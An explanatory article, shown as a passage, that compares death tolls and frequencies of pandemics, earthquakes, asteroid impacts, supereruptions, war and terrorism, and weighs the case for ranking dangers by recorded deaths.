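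The other estimate comes from a simulation that Madhav and colleagues published in 2023 through the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. They argue that too few severe pandemics have occurred to show the full range of what could happen. Their model starts an outbreak with randomly chosen properties, such as where the virus jumps from animals to people, how easily it spreads and how often it kills. It then follows the disease along travel routes, allowing for vaccines and other countermeasures, until transmission stops. The team repeated this to produce 100,000 versions of the coming year.

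Averaged over all those years, influenza and new coronaviruses killed 2.5 million people a year, about 1.6 million of them from influenza. Ebola and similar viruses kill a large share of the people they infect, but they added only 26,000 deaths a year because they spread less easily.

| Worldwide deaths from one respiratory pandemic | Chance in any year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
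| at least 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| at least 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| at least 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

Most simulated years had few deaths or none. About half of the simulated outbreaks killed an average of about 120 people each, while the 1.4% that killed more than 50 million accounted for 68% of all deaths. The average of 2.5 million deaths a year therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions about pandemics larger than any in the past century.

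Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, or once in 33 to 50 years. This agrees with Marani's 2% but not with Madhav and colleagues' own model. They cite 6.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths, and in their model a pandemic with at least that many deaths has a nearly 5% chance of happening each year. A yearly chance of 2–3% corresponds to about 22 to 35 million deaths, which is closer to the higher estimates of excess deaths from COVID-19. If COVID-19 killed 18 million people, a similar pandemic would happen about once in 30 years in the model.

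Two rough checks suggest that the simulation is at least plausible. First, if the 1918 pandemic killed 2% of humanity, near the middle of the published range, the model gives a return period of 333 years for a pandemic that kills the same share, not far from Marani's 400. Second, the published range for 1918 is equivalent to 80 to 450 million deaths in today's population. Spread over the 108 years since, that is 0.7 to 4.2 million deaths a year, a range that includes the simulation's average of 2.5 million.

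Neither check shows that the estimate is precise. The published error margins reflect only random variation between simulated years, not the chance that the model is wrong. The formula for longer periods assumes that the risk stays at its present level and that each year is independent of the last. The simulation leaves out bacteria, diseases carried by mosquitoes, unknown kinds of pathogen, laboratory accidents and deliberate release, so the authors regard their total as a lower bound. But the model could also overestimate deaths if governments and the public reacted more strongly to a severe pandemic than it assumes. Outsiders can't fully examine the model because much of the code and data belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that has employed most of the authors and sells disease-monitoring services.

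### The deadliest earthquakes

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shaanxi, China, 1556 | about 8 | 830,000 |
| Tangshan, China, 1976 | about 7.6 | 242,000–655,000 |
| Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami, 2004 | 9.1 | about 227,000 |
| Haiti, 2010 | 7.0 | 46,000–316,000 |
| Turkey and Syria, 2023 | 7.8 | about 60,000 |
| Venezuela, 2026 | 7.2 and 7.5 | at least 6,509 |

The toll of 830,000 for the Shaanxi earthquake comes from Chinese records of the time. Many people there lived in caves dug into soft hillsides, and the caves collapsed on them during a winter night. Some modern researchers think that the collapses killed far fewer people, and that many of the rest died later of hunger and disease or moved away.

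The Tangshan earthquake struck an industrial city of about a million people before dawn. China's government refused foreign aid and did not publish a death toll until 1979, when it gave a figure of about 242,000. By then a figure of 655,000, apparently from an early provincial estimate, had spread abroad, and it still appears in some lists. Most specialists now use the official figure, although the government's secrecy gave outsiders good reason to distrust it. A toll of 655,000 would be about two-thirds of the city's population, which is hard to reconcile with the number of survivors.

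Nobody properly counted the deaths from Haiti's 2010 earthquake. Trucks carried bodies to mass graves outside Port-au-Prince, and the country had no reliable register of deaths. The government first announced about 230,000 deaths and raised this to 316,000 on the first anniversary, without explaining how it reached either number. A household survey by Athena Kolbe and colleagues suggested about 159,000. A survey-based report commissioned by the American aid agency USAID estimated 46,000 to 85,000, but US officials questioned its methods. Such surveys have difficulty counting deaths in families that moved away, and they miss households in which everyone died. Critics of the government's figure have said the government had an incentive to exaggerate because a higher toll attracts aid.

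Venezuela has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Two earthquakes hit the country on 24 June 2026 and brought down at least 190 buildings in the coastal state of La Guaira. Two months later, the interim government had counted 6,509 deaths, according to CP24's *Venezuela quake death toll surpasses 6,500* (2026). Workers had cleared only 28% of the rubble by then, according to Europa Press' *Ascienden a más de 6.500 los muertos por el doble terremoto* (2026). The government has not updated the toll since, although volunteers were still recovering bodies in late November, as Runrun.es' *Cinco meses de los terremotos* (2026) reports.

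The number of missing people is even less certain. The government's figure has stayed at 157 since the day after the earthquakes, but Chile, Spain, Italy and Portugal alone have reported at least 305 missing people. In August the state's governor put the number at around 1,400 and experts projected up to 10,000, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Death toll from Venezuela quakes rises past 6,000* (2026). The final death toll could therefore be more than double the official one.

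### Buildings and cities

Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck Chile in February 2010 released about 500 times as much energy as the one in Haiti six weeks earlier, but it killed far fewer people, around 525. Chile had enforced strict building rules for decades, while many buildings in Port-au-Prince were heavy concrete with too little steel. Haiti's earthquake was also shallow and close to the capital, so better construction explains much of the difference in deaths, but not all.

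Other earthquakes in the summer of 2026 show that magnitude is a poor guide to deaths. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit western Colombia on 10 August (WPLG, *Magnitude 7.4 quake rocks western Colombia, killing at least 111 people*, 2026) and had killed 329 people by 22 August (Teraz.sk, *REKORDNÝ POČET OBETÍ*, 2026), about a twentieth of Venezuela's toll. Soon after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit southwestern Japan in July, rescuers had found 13 people dead (Euronews, *13 people found dead after 7.1 magnitude quake hits southwestern Japan*, 2026). That was an early count, but Japan's building standards are among the strictest in the world.

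Most earthquakes kill nobody because few people live near them. A large earthquake kills many people when it strikes near a city full of weak buildings, and the toll tends to be higher at night, when people are asleep indoors. Governments can reduce the toll by requiring stronger buildings. Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham found in 2011 that 83% of deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes over the previous thirty years had occurred in countries that were unusually corrupt for their level of income. They argued that builders in such countries could ignore the rules or bribe inspectors.

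### Earthquake deaths this century

Holzer and Savage found in *Global earthquake fatalities and population* (2013) that the number of earthquakes killing more than 50,000 people rises in proportion to the world's population. This is because more people live in vulnerable buildings in earthquake zones, not because earthquakes have become more frequent.

They then applied this relationship to a United Nations projection of 10.1 billion people in 2100. The twentieth century had seven earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people, and they predict about 20 (±4) in the twenty-first. They expect the number that kill more than 100,000 to rise from four to about nine. They predict 2.57 million (±0.64 million) earthquake deaths over the century, including those from smaller earthquakes. This assumes that each earthquake in the group killing more than 100,000 kills 193,000 people, the average since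 1900.

Other versions of the projection are higher. CBS News' *Earthquake deaths to reach 3.5 million by 2100* gives a range of 2.3 to 5 million, depending on the catalogue of past earthquakes used, and describes 3.5 million as the estimate from the most reliable catalogue. Holzer (2014), summarizing his work, expected deaths to double or triple from 1.5 million in the twentieth century. The published figure of 2.57 million is an increase of only about 70%, which implies that an individual's risk of dying in an earthquake will fall, because the average population this century will be nearly three times as large as in the last.

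According to Live Science's *Earthquake Deaths to Reach 3.5 Million by 2100*, only one earthquake per century killed more than 50,000 people before 1900. Older catalogues probably missed some disasters, which would make the later increase look steeper than it was. The projection of 3.5 million deaths also assumes that buildings will remain about as dangerous as they are now.

Earthquakes had killed more than 700,000 people this century by early 2013, and the total is now about 800,000. That is roughly 31,000 a year, slightly above the central estimate of 26,000. The Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake account for a large part of the total, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if earthquakes killed 5 million people over the century, the average would be 50,000 a year, a fiftieth of the annual deaths that Madhav and colleagues estimate for pandemics.

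### Why an earthquake has a ceiling

Earthquakes kill people within a limited area because shaking weakens with distance from the fault. The buildings that collapse are usually within tens of kilometres of it, or somewhat further away on soft ground. The largest earthquakes break faults around a thousand kilometres long, but most of those faults lie under the sea. A tsunami can kill people across an ocean, but only on low-lying coasts. The worst case is probably a direct hit on a very large, badly built city. Bilham has warned that such an earthquake could kill a million people, more than any earthquake on record.

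A virus has no such limit, because every infected person can carry it somewhere new. If each case leads to two more, with five days between rounds of infection, the thirtieth round would produce over a billion new cases after five months. In practice, immunity and changes in behaviour slow the spread long before then, but distance does little to stop it. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people. Six of them boarded international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

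## How many people asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions could kill

No one has confirmed a death from an asteroid impact, and the last supereruption (an eruption of the largest class, which ejects roughly a thousand cubic kilometres of material or more) happened long before written records. Researchers therefore use craters, telescope surveys and layers of volcanic ash to estimate how often such events happen, then use models to estimate how many people each would kill. The frequency estimates are fairly reliable for asteroids and less so for volcanoes. The death estimates are very uncertain for both, because most victims would die of hunger, far from the crater or the volcano.

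### How often asteroids hit the Earth

Erosion has erased most of the Earth's craters, so geologists also count those on the Moon, which last for billions of years. Most of the recent estimates start instead from telescope surveys. Astronomers count the near-Earth objects they have found (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's), estimate how many they have missed, and calculate how often objects on such orbits would hit the Earth.

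Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, did this for objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region. They generated five million imaginary objects with realistic orbits and followed each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives the yearly chance for a single object:

3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150) = 0.000000004

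Astronomers had found 10,502 objects of this size by mid-2023. Nugent and colleagues took that to be 46% of the total, which implies that about 22,800 exist. Multiplying that total by the impact rate per object gives one impact every 11,000 years on average.

Three hits are too few for a precise estimate. The team calculated that the return period would have been about 17,000 years with two hits and about 8,000 with four, but that range understates the uncertainty. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a return period of about 3,800 to 53,000 years. Two other recent studies estimated about 25,000 years. Those estimates are probably better, because six undergraduates did the calculation for Nugent's team in one semester and had no time to simulate more objects.

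The team also reports that an impact of this size is more likely than being struck by lightning. This compares the chance of an impact *anywhere on Earth* during a 71-year lifetime, about 0.6%, with one person's chance of being struck, so it doesn't mean that asteroids are more dangerous to that person than lightning.

### What an impact destroys

In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a report for NASA, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) simulated nearly 60 million asteroid impacts with different sizes, densities, speeds, angles and locations. They calculated the area where the blast would wreck buildings and the area where the heat would cause third-degree burns, and counted everyone inside the larger area as a casualty. Some of those people would survive, so the figures for smaller impacts overstate deaths.

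The table combines their casualty figures with return periods from several sources. The return periods for the two largest sizes come from the physicist Mark Boslough's *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (2019).

| Diameter | Return period | Likely damage | Average casualties per impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres (Chelyabinsk, 2013) | roughly 50–100 years | broken windows across a city | 71 |
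| 50–60 metres (Tunguska, 1908) | about 1,000 years | an area the size of a large city | 400–560 |
| 140 metres | 11,000–25,000 years | a region | 44,000 |
| 1 kilometre | 500,000 years | a large country, and perhaps harvests worldwide | 111 million |
| 5 kilometres | 30 million years | harvests worldwide | 3.2 billion |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | most species, as when the dinosaurs died out | over 4.6 billion |

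Death tolls from individual impacts vary widely around these averages. The Chelyabinsk asteroid exploded high above a Russian city and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass, but killed nobody. The Tunguska explosion flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest where hardly anyone lived. Most asteroids of these sizes would fall in the sea or on thinly populated land, and the few that hit cities directly would account for most of the average death toll.

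Where an asteroid hits matters much less if it is above a certain size. The explosion throws pulverised rock and sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere. Hot debris falls over a wide area and starts fires, which add soot. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures fall and plants grow poorly or stop growing. Even people on the other side of the world lose their harvests and starve.

Nobody knows how large an asteroid has to be to do this. Boslough thinks there may be no definite size, since the same asteroid could start firestorms if it hit one place but have little worldwide effect if it fell in a deep ocean. Stokes and colleagues used assumptions from a 2003 NASA report about the share of humanity that would become casualties at each level of energy, rather than modelling harvests. At a million megatons of TNT, the share is most likely 30% but could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.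 A typical one-kilometre asteroid would release very roughly 60,000 megatons, close to the energy at which worldwide casualties are assumed to begin.

Stokes and colleagues calculate about 2,500 expected casualties a year from all impacts. About 2,435 of these come from worldwide effects, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumptions about those effects. Asteroids between one and two kilometres across account for about 70% of the total.

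Large impacts account for most of a person's risk of being killed by an asteroid. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* puts a person's yearly chance of dying in a Tunguska-like impact at one in 500 million. If an impact that kills a quarter of humanity happens once in a million years, the yearly chance of dying in one is one in four million, or 125 times higher.

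### Harris's comparison with terrorism

The astronomer Alan Harris, in *Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks*, used averages like these to compare impacts with terrorism. He assumed a world population of six billion and a lifespan of 80 years:

lifetime chance of death = deaths per year × 80 ÷ 6 billion

For terrorism, he used US State Department figures for 1997 to 2004, which averaged about 1,000 deaths a year. Over an 80-year lifetime, that is 80,000 deaths, or one person in 75,000. Without the September 11 attacks, the average was about 600 a year, and he put the lifetime risk at one in 120,000.

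For impacts, Harris used a NASA study he had worked on, which estimated about 1,300 deaths a year. That makes 104,000 deaths over a lifetime, or about one person in 60,000. By then, astronomers had ruled out about half of this risk by finding asteroids and checking their orbits, so he lowered the chance to about one in 100,000. He concluded that terrorism and impacts were about equally dangerous, and that an insurer should charge much the same premium for either. The insurer would pay out a little on terrorism every year, but nothing on asteroids until an impact killed everyone.

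The arithmetic is correct, but the State Department figures covered only *international* terrorism, and most victims of terrorism die in attacks by people from their own country. START's database, which includes domestic attacks, records about 11,300 deaths a year from 2000 to 2014. With that figure, Harris's formula gives odds of dying in a terrorist attack of about one in 6,600, so terrorism was several times deadlier than impacts on average, even without allowing for asteroid surveys.

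### How surveys lowered the estimate

In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the first thorough estimate of deaths from asteroid impacts, about 3,000 a year. Most of those deaths would come from the largest asteroids, so in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. There are only about a thousand of these, and they are the easiest to see. Astronomers have now found more than 90% of them, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the foreseeable future.

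Researchers say that such discoveries "retire" risk. Once astronomers know that an asteroid will miss Earth, they can stop counting it among the unknown objects that might hit, although, as Boslough explains, finding it doesn't change its path. If they find one that will hit, they may have time to deflect it.

Estimates since then have not fallen steadily, because the models changed along with the surveys. In 2003 NASA's Science Definition Team expected about 300 casualties a year to remain after 2008, more than half of them from tsunamis. Harris estimated 91 deaths a year in 2009, which a National Research Council report compared with 36,000 for earthquakes, according to Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) gives a higher figure of 180 a year for asteroids still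 undiscovered in 2023. Of these deaths, 170 come from worldwide effects, 10 from impacts on land and fewer than one from impacts at sea. The estimate for tsunamis fell so far because newer research showed that only about 1% of the energy of an impact at sea goes into waves.

Stokes and colleagues estimated 2,500 casualties a year from all asteroids and 180 from the undiscovered ones, a reduction of 93%. This is the fairest measure of what the surveys achieved, because both figures come from the same model.

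Even the lower figures depend on how large an asteroid must be to cause worldwide famine. Boslough (2010), in *Minority Opinion*, objected that Harris's figure of 91 deaths a year assumed a low threshold, and that the best estimate at the time was three kilometres across. Astronomers had already found every asteroid that large. About half of the 91 deaths came from impacts above the assumed threshold, so raising it to three kilometres would remove nearly all of those deaths.

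With 180 casualties a year and today's population of about 8.2 billion, Harris's formula gives a one in 570,000 lifetime chance of being killed by an asteroid impact. Slate's *I recently wrote about the odds of getting hit by a meteorite* (2008) reports a similar figure that Harris calculated later, one in 700,000. For terrorism, the 5,582 deaths of 2025 give a chance of one in 18,000. Harris found the two risks about equal, but the risk from terrorism is now about 30 times that from asteroids.

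Smaller asteroids remain a problem because astronomers have found only about half of those above 140 metres. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile could raise that share to around 70%, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *11,000 new asteroids discovered by a brand new observatory*. An infrared space telescope built for the same search will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). Comets from the outer solar system are harder to catalogue because they may not have come near the Sun for thousands of years. They can hit at three times the speed of a typical asteroid, with nine times the energy for the same mass. But they are rare, and Stokes and colleagues estimate that they account for about 1% of the total risk.

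### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By February 2025 the chance had reached about 3%, and the asteroid was at level 3 on the Torino Scale, which rates impact dangers from 0 to 10. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, give its diameter as 40 to 100 metres. A 100-metre asteroid would have about sixteen times the mass of a 40-metre one, and so about sixteen times the energy.

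Measurements with the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across. At that size, if it hit the Moon, it would release energy equal to about 6.5 megatons of TNT (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*). An impact on Earth would have released a broadly similar amount. In the 2017 model, an asteroid of this size causes about 560 deaths on average, but the line of possible impact points crossed parts of Africa and South Asia, where an explosion over a large city could have killed far more people.

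The estimated chance of an impact often rises before it drops to zero. Early observations leave a wide band of possible paths, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As astronomers narrow the band, the Earth covers a larger share of it, until the band no longer includes the Earth. By March 2025 they had ruled out an impact on Earth in 2032, but the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon.

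By February 2026, the asteroid 2024 YR4 was too faint for telescopes on the ground, and would stay so until 2028. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues observed it that month with the Webb telescope. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), they report that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre and can't hit the Earth in the next 100 years. They expect new surveys to find many more objects of this size, which will often fade from view before astronomers can work out their paths.

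### How often the largest eruptions happen

Volcanologists can't retire risk in this way, because they have no means of showing that a volcano will stay quiet for a century. They estimate the frequency of eruptions from the ash and pumice that past ones left behind. They measure size by magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

Each whole step in eruption magnitude means ten times as much erupted material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was about magnitude 7. A supereruption is magnitude 8 or above, which means it erupts at least a trillion tonnes of material.

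Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. The record is much thinner for older eruptions because erosion removes deposits and later eruptions bury them. For each range of sizes, the team therefore used only the period for which they judged the record nearly complete. This was roughly the last 2,000 years for most sizes, but for the very largest eruptions they had to use all 100,000.

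An eruption at least as large as Tambora is estimated to happen about once in 1,200 years, with a 95% range of 680 to 2,100, and a supereruption about once in 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000. In 2004 Ben Mason and colleagues had estimated one supereruption every 45,000 to 714,000 years, a range that barely overlaps with the newer one.

Mason's team counted 42 supereruptions over 36 million years. Some deposits that old have certainly disappeared, which makes supereruptions look rarer than they are. The period also includes bursts of unusually intense volcanic activity, so its average rate of supereruptions may not apply today.

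The shorter record reduces these problems but contains very few supereruptions. Rougier and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes, so that the more numerous smaller ones help determine the frequency of the largest. They acknowledge that this would be a mistake if supereruptions have fundamentally different causes. Their curve also implies that the record of the past 100,000 years, which contains only four eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5, is missing about eight more. Geologists might have overlooked that many, but until they find some of them, 17,000 years between supereruptions is better treated as a plausible estimate than as a measurement.

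### How an eruption cuts harvests

Ash does most of its damage near the volcano, and most of it falls to the ground within days or weeks. Sulphur dioxide has much wider effects. A powerful eruption carries it into the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain that would otherwise wash it out. Over several weeks the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. Winds spread the droplets around the world, and the droplets reflect some sunlight back into space for a year or more.

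Even a small drop in average temperature can ruin crops, because one frost in early summer may kill a whole planting and a cooler season may end before grain ripens. Cooling also weakens the monsoons, so farmers in the tropics can lose their harvest to drought.

Agung, a volcano in Bali, ejected about a billion tonnes of material in 1963 and cooled the world by 0.2–0.3°C for about a year, according to Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought*. The Toba supereruption in Sumatra was about 10,000 times larger, but it did not cool the world 10,000 times as much. Magnitude is a measure of the rock ejected, whereas the cooling comes from sunlight-reflecting droplets formed from sulphur, and some magmas contain much more sulphur than others. Large amounts of sulphur also produce larger droplets, which reflect less light for their weight and fall out of the air sooner.

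### Tambora, 1815

Tambora's eruption killed about 11,000 people directly, most of them in fast-moving flows of hot gas and ash. Ash then buried fields on Sumbawa and neighbouring Lombok, and many more died of hunger and disease. An older total of 92,000 deaths still appears in many lists. Jean-Claude Tanguy and colleagues reduced it to about 60,000 in 1998 after checking the original accounts, and Clive Oppenheimer estimated about 71,000 in 2003. By any of these estimates, at least four-fifths of the deaths were indirect.

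None of the totals includes deaths further from Tambora. The world cooled by around half a degree, and 1816 became known as the "year without a summer". Crops failed in New England and much of western Europe, food riots broke out, and typhus spread among hungry people in Ireland. Historians can't say how many of these deaths Tambora caused, because Europe was also recovering from the Napoleonic Wars and the decade had already been cold.

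An eruption that kills 71,000 people every 1,200 years averages about 60 deaths a year. Scaled to today's population, the average is nearly 500, less than a tenth of the deaths from terrorism in 2025.

### Toba and the human population

Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago with a magnitude of about 9.1. The anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued in 1998 that it caused a volcanic winter which reduced humanity to 10,000 people or fewer. His main evidence was the surprisingly small genetic variation among living humans, which suggests that their ancestral population was once very small. In some climate models, the eruption also cools the world by more than 10°C.

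The genetic evidence is weaker than it first appears. Geneticists can't date the small population to within thousands of years. The pattern is also strongest in people whose ancestors left Africa, and the migration of a few small groups would have produced it without any disaster.

Archaeologists have found little sign of a population collapse. At Jwalapuram in southern India, Michael Petraglia and colleagues found similar stone tools above and below a layer of Toba's ash. At Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, people kept living there after the ash fell, and sediments from Lake Malawi show no marked cooling in East Africa at the time. Similar tools don't prove that the same people survived, and a coastal site may have been an unusually good refuge. But a crash that nearly wiped out humanity should have left gaps in the record of human occupation at some of these sites, so Ambrose's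 theory is probably wrong. Toba may still have been devastating closer to Sumatra.

Small bands of hunter-gatherers survived, but that is only limited reassurance about how many people could die today. They could move and change what they ate, while more than eight billion people now depend on yearly harvests of a few grains.

### Expected deaths from a supereruption

No supereruption has happened since people began farming, so any death toll is an assumption. The table uses a low assumption of 1% of humanity (82 million people) and a high assumption of 25% (about 2 billion). Chapman and Morrison used 25% of humanity as the minimum death toll of a globally catastrophic impact.

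| Return period | Expected annual deaths if 1% die | Expected annual deaths if 25% die |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 years | 16,000 | 394,000 |
| 17,000 years | 4,800 | 121,000 |
| 45,000 years | 1,800 | 46,000 |
| 714,000 years | 115 | 2,900 |

If a supervolcanic eruption happens once every 17,000 years on average, the low assumption gives slightly fewer deaths a year than terrorism caused in 2025. The high assumption gives about four times the yearly average for earthquakes this century. Deaths near the volcano hardly affect these averages, since even a million would add only about 60 a year.

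The famine estimate matters about as much as the return period. It depends on how much sulphur reaches the stratosphere, how many harvests fail in a row and how people respond. The world usually has a few months' supply of grain in storage, unevenly spread between countries. More than a third of crop calories go to animals, and people could eat much of that feed instead. If governments shared food and farmers switched quickly to hardier crops, deaths might stay near the low assumption. But in 2007 and 2008, during far smaller shortages, several large rice and wheat exporters restricted sales abroad to protect their own consumers.

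## The case for ranking dangers by the deaths on record

The simplest way to decide which dangers matter most is to count the people each has killed. For each danger, the table gives the worst known event, how often such events happen, and how many people it kills in a typical year.

| Danger | Worst event | Share of world population | Return period | Typical yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
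| Terrorism | September 11, 2001: about 3,000 deaths | 0.00005% | unknown; one since 1970 | 5,600 in 2025; 11,300 on average in 2000–2014 |
| War | Second World War: 55–85 million | 2.4–3.7% | disputed; two world wars since 1914 | 245,000 direct deaths in 2025; 0.6–1 million on average since 1914 from the world wars alone |
| Pandemics | Black Death: 75–200 million | 17–44% | unknown; two plagues of roughly this size in 1,500 years | 0.7–1.7 million on average since 1918 |
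| Earthquakes | Shaanxi, 1556: 830,000 | 0.2% | unknown; one in the past 500 years | 31,000 on average this century |
| Asteroid impacts | none on record | over half, if a ten-kilometre asteroid hit | 100 million years | none recorded; 180 expected |
| Supereruptions | Toba, 74,000 years ago: toll unknown | 1–25% assumed for a future one | about 17,000 years | none recorded; 4,800–121,000 expected |

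The average for pandemics combines the 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. The two figures for terrorism come from different databases.

Pandemics and war rank highest, with similar death tolls. Earthquakes are a distant third and terrorism is fourth. Asteroids and supervolcanoes come last because their yearly death tolls are predicted rather than recorded.

A single event can't establish how often events of its size happen, and one new event can change how unusual the worst one looks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) described September 11 as nearly six times as deadly as the next largest terrorist event. After Islamic State's massacre at Camp Speicher two years later, it was less than twice as deadly as the next largest.

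### The deadliest catastrophes in history

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He kept the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when they began: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. No terrorist attack has come close to that threshold. Today 0.1% of humanity is about 8 million people, or 2,700 times the number killed on September 11.

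Steinhardt then looked for events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, and found 17. A draft of his survey, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them with their death tolls, which add up as follows.

| Cause | Events | Total deaths | Largest share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 5 | 217 million | 27% (Black Death) |
| Wars | 4 | 105 million | 4.6% (An Lushan Rebellion) |
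| Famines | 8 | 92 million | 1.7% (Great Famine of 1315–1317) |

Steinhardt counts five wars and four epidemics in the text, but the list has four wars and five epidemics. The division by cause is also rough, because wars and bad government caused many famines, and epidemics killed more people where hunger had weakened them. Famine killed nearly as many people as war did in the listed events, but comparisons of terrorism with other dangers seldom include it.

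Eleven of the 17 catastrophes happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt assumes that an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, and so estimates a rate of 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. That may be too high, because only the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death killed so large a share, and two events in about 2,250 years is a rate of 0.09% a year.

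The list is probably missing many older events, since catastrophes of every kind appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Catastrophes became rarer after about 1950. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five wars that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half. Better food production may have reduced famine permanently, but he is less confident that the decline in war will last.

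### The argument for following the death toll

The case for ranking dangers by recorded deaths rests on three claims:

1. A death counts the same whatever caused it.
2. Past deaths are the best available guide to future ones.
3. Money, research and political attention should therefore go to the dangers that kill the most people.

The first argument is about fairness, since a child who dies under a collapsed school loses as much as a child who dies in a bombing. Anyone who thinks the bombing matters more has to say how much more, and a modest extra weight makes little difference to the ranking. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* reports that an assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual $7.5 million, because people dread terrorism and can't control it. Counting every terrorism death twice would still leave terrorism below earthquakes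 in the table.

Steinhardt defends using past deaths because good forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened. Detailed stories about the future are persuasive, but each added detail makes them less likely to come true. A technology's novelty isn't enough reason to discard the record either, because none of the many things people have invented has yet killed 1% of humanity. A stronger reason would be that the technology resembles things that have killed on that scale, for instance by copying itself as a virus does. Steinhardt thinks artificial intelligence does resemble them. Starting from the historical record, he puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years at 5%, then adds 10 percentage points for AI.

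The third claim is strongest as a point about limits, since no programme can save more people than the danger would otherwise kill. If terrorism kills 5,600 people a year, a programme that prevented all of those deaths would save fewer people than one that prevented 1% of pandemic deaths, which would save at least 7,000.

Public attention doesn't closely follow the death toll. The data researcher Hannah Ritchie compared American deaths with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. UnHerd reports that homicide's share of coverage was 31 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was about 4,000 times.

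### Fifty years of terrorism and natural disasters

Wilson and Noy (2023), in *Fifty years of peril*, compared terrorism with natural disasters between 1970 and 2019. They took attacks from START's Global Terrorism Database and disasters from EM-DAT, and left out 1993 because START's records for that year are missing. They kept only events that killed at least ten people or injured at least 100. This left 10,331 attacks and 6,535 disasters, in 178 countries with 99% of the world's population.

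Noy had earlier developed an index that converts deaths, injuries and damage into life-years lost:

life-years lost = M × (92 − A) + N × 0.054 × 3 + (1 − c) × Y ÷ P

- M is the number of deaths and A is the median age in the country, because the databases rarely give the victims' ages. The index assumes that everyone would otherwise have lived to 92.
- N is the number of people injured. Each loses 5.4% of their welfare for three years, which equals about two months of life.
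- Y is the cost of the damage, P is the country's yearly income per person, and c is the share of time that people don't spend working. This part converts damage into the years of life it takes to earn the money back.

The median attack in the study killed 16 people. In a country with a median age of 30, those deaths equal 16 × 62, or 992, life-years. The median disaster caused $100 million of damage. If people spend a quarter of their time working, that damage equals 12,500 life-years where the average income is $2,000, but only 500 where it is $50,000. Noy designed the index this way because losing a dollar does less harm in a rich country than in a poor one (Victoria University of Wellington, 2015).

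| Millions of life-years lost, 1970–2019 | Deaths | Injuries | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 18.6 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 18.9 |
| Natural disasters | 253.1 | 1.4 | 201.9 | 456.4 |

Disasters caused the loss of 24 times as many life-years as terrorism over the half-century. The Tangshan earthquake alone accounted for nearly 26 million, more than all terrorism in that period. Averaged over everyone alive in those years, the loss was about four weeks of life per person from disasters and about one day from terrorism.

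Natural disasters did more harm than terrorism in 149 countries and less in 20. The other nine had no events large enough to include. Nicaragua lost more life-years per person to terrorism than any other country, mostly during the fighting of the 1980s, but it lost four times as many to disasters. In the 20 countries where terrorism did more harm, a government that ranks dangers by deaths should put terrorism ahead of natural disasters, whatever the world total.

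### How well the result holds up

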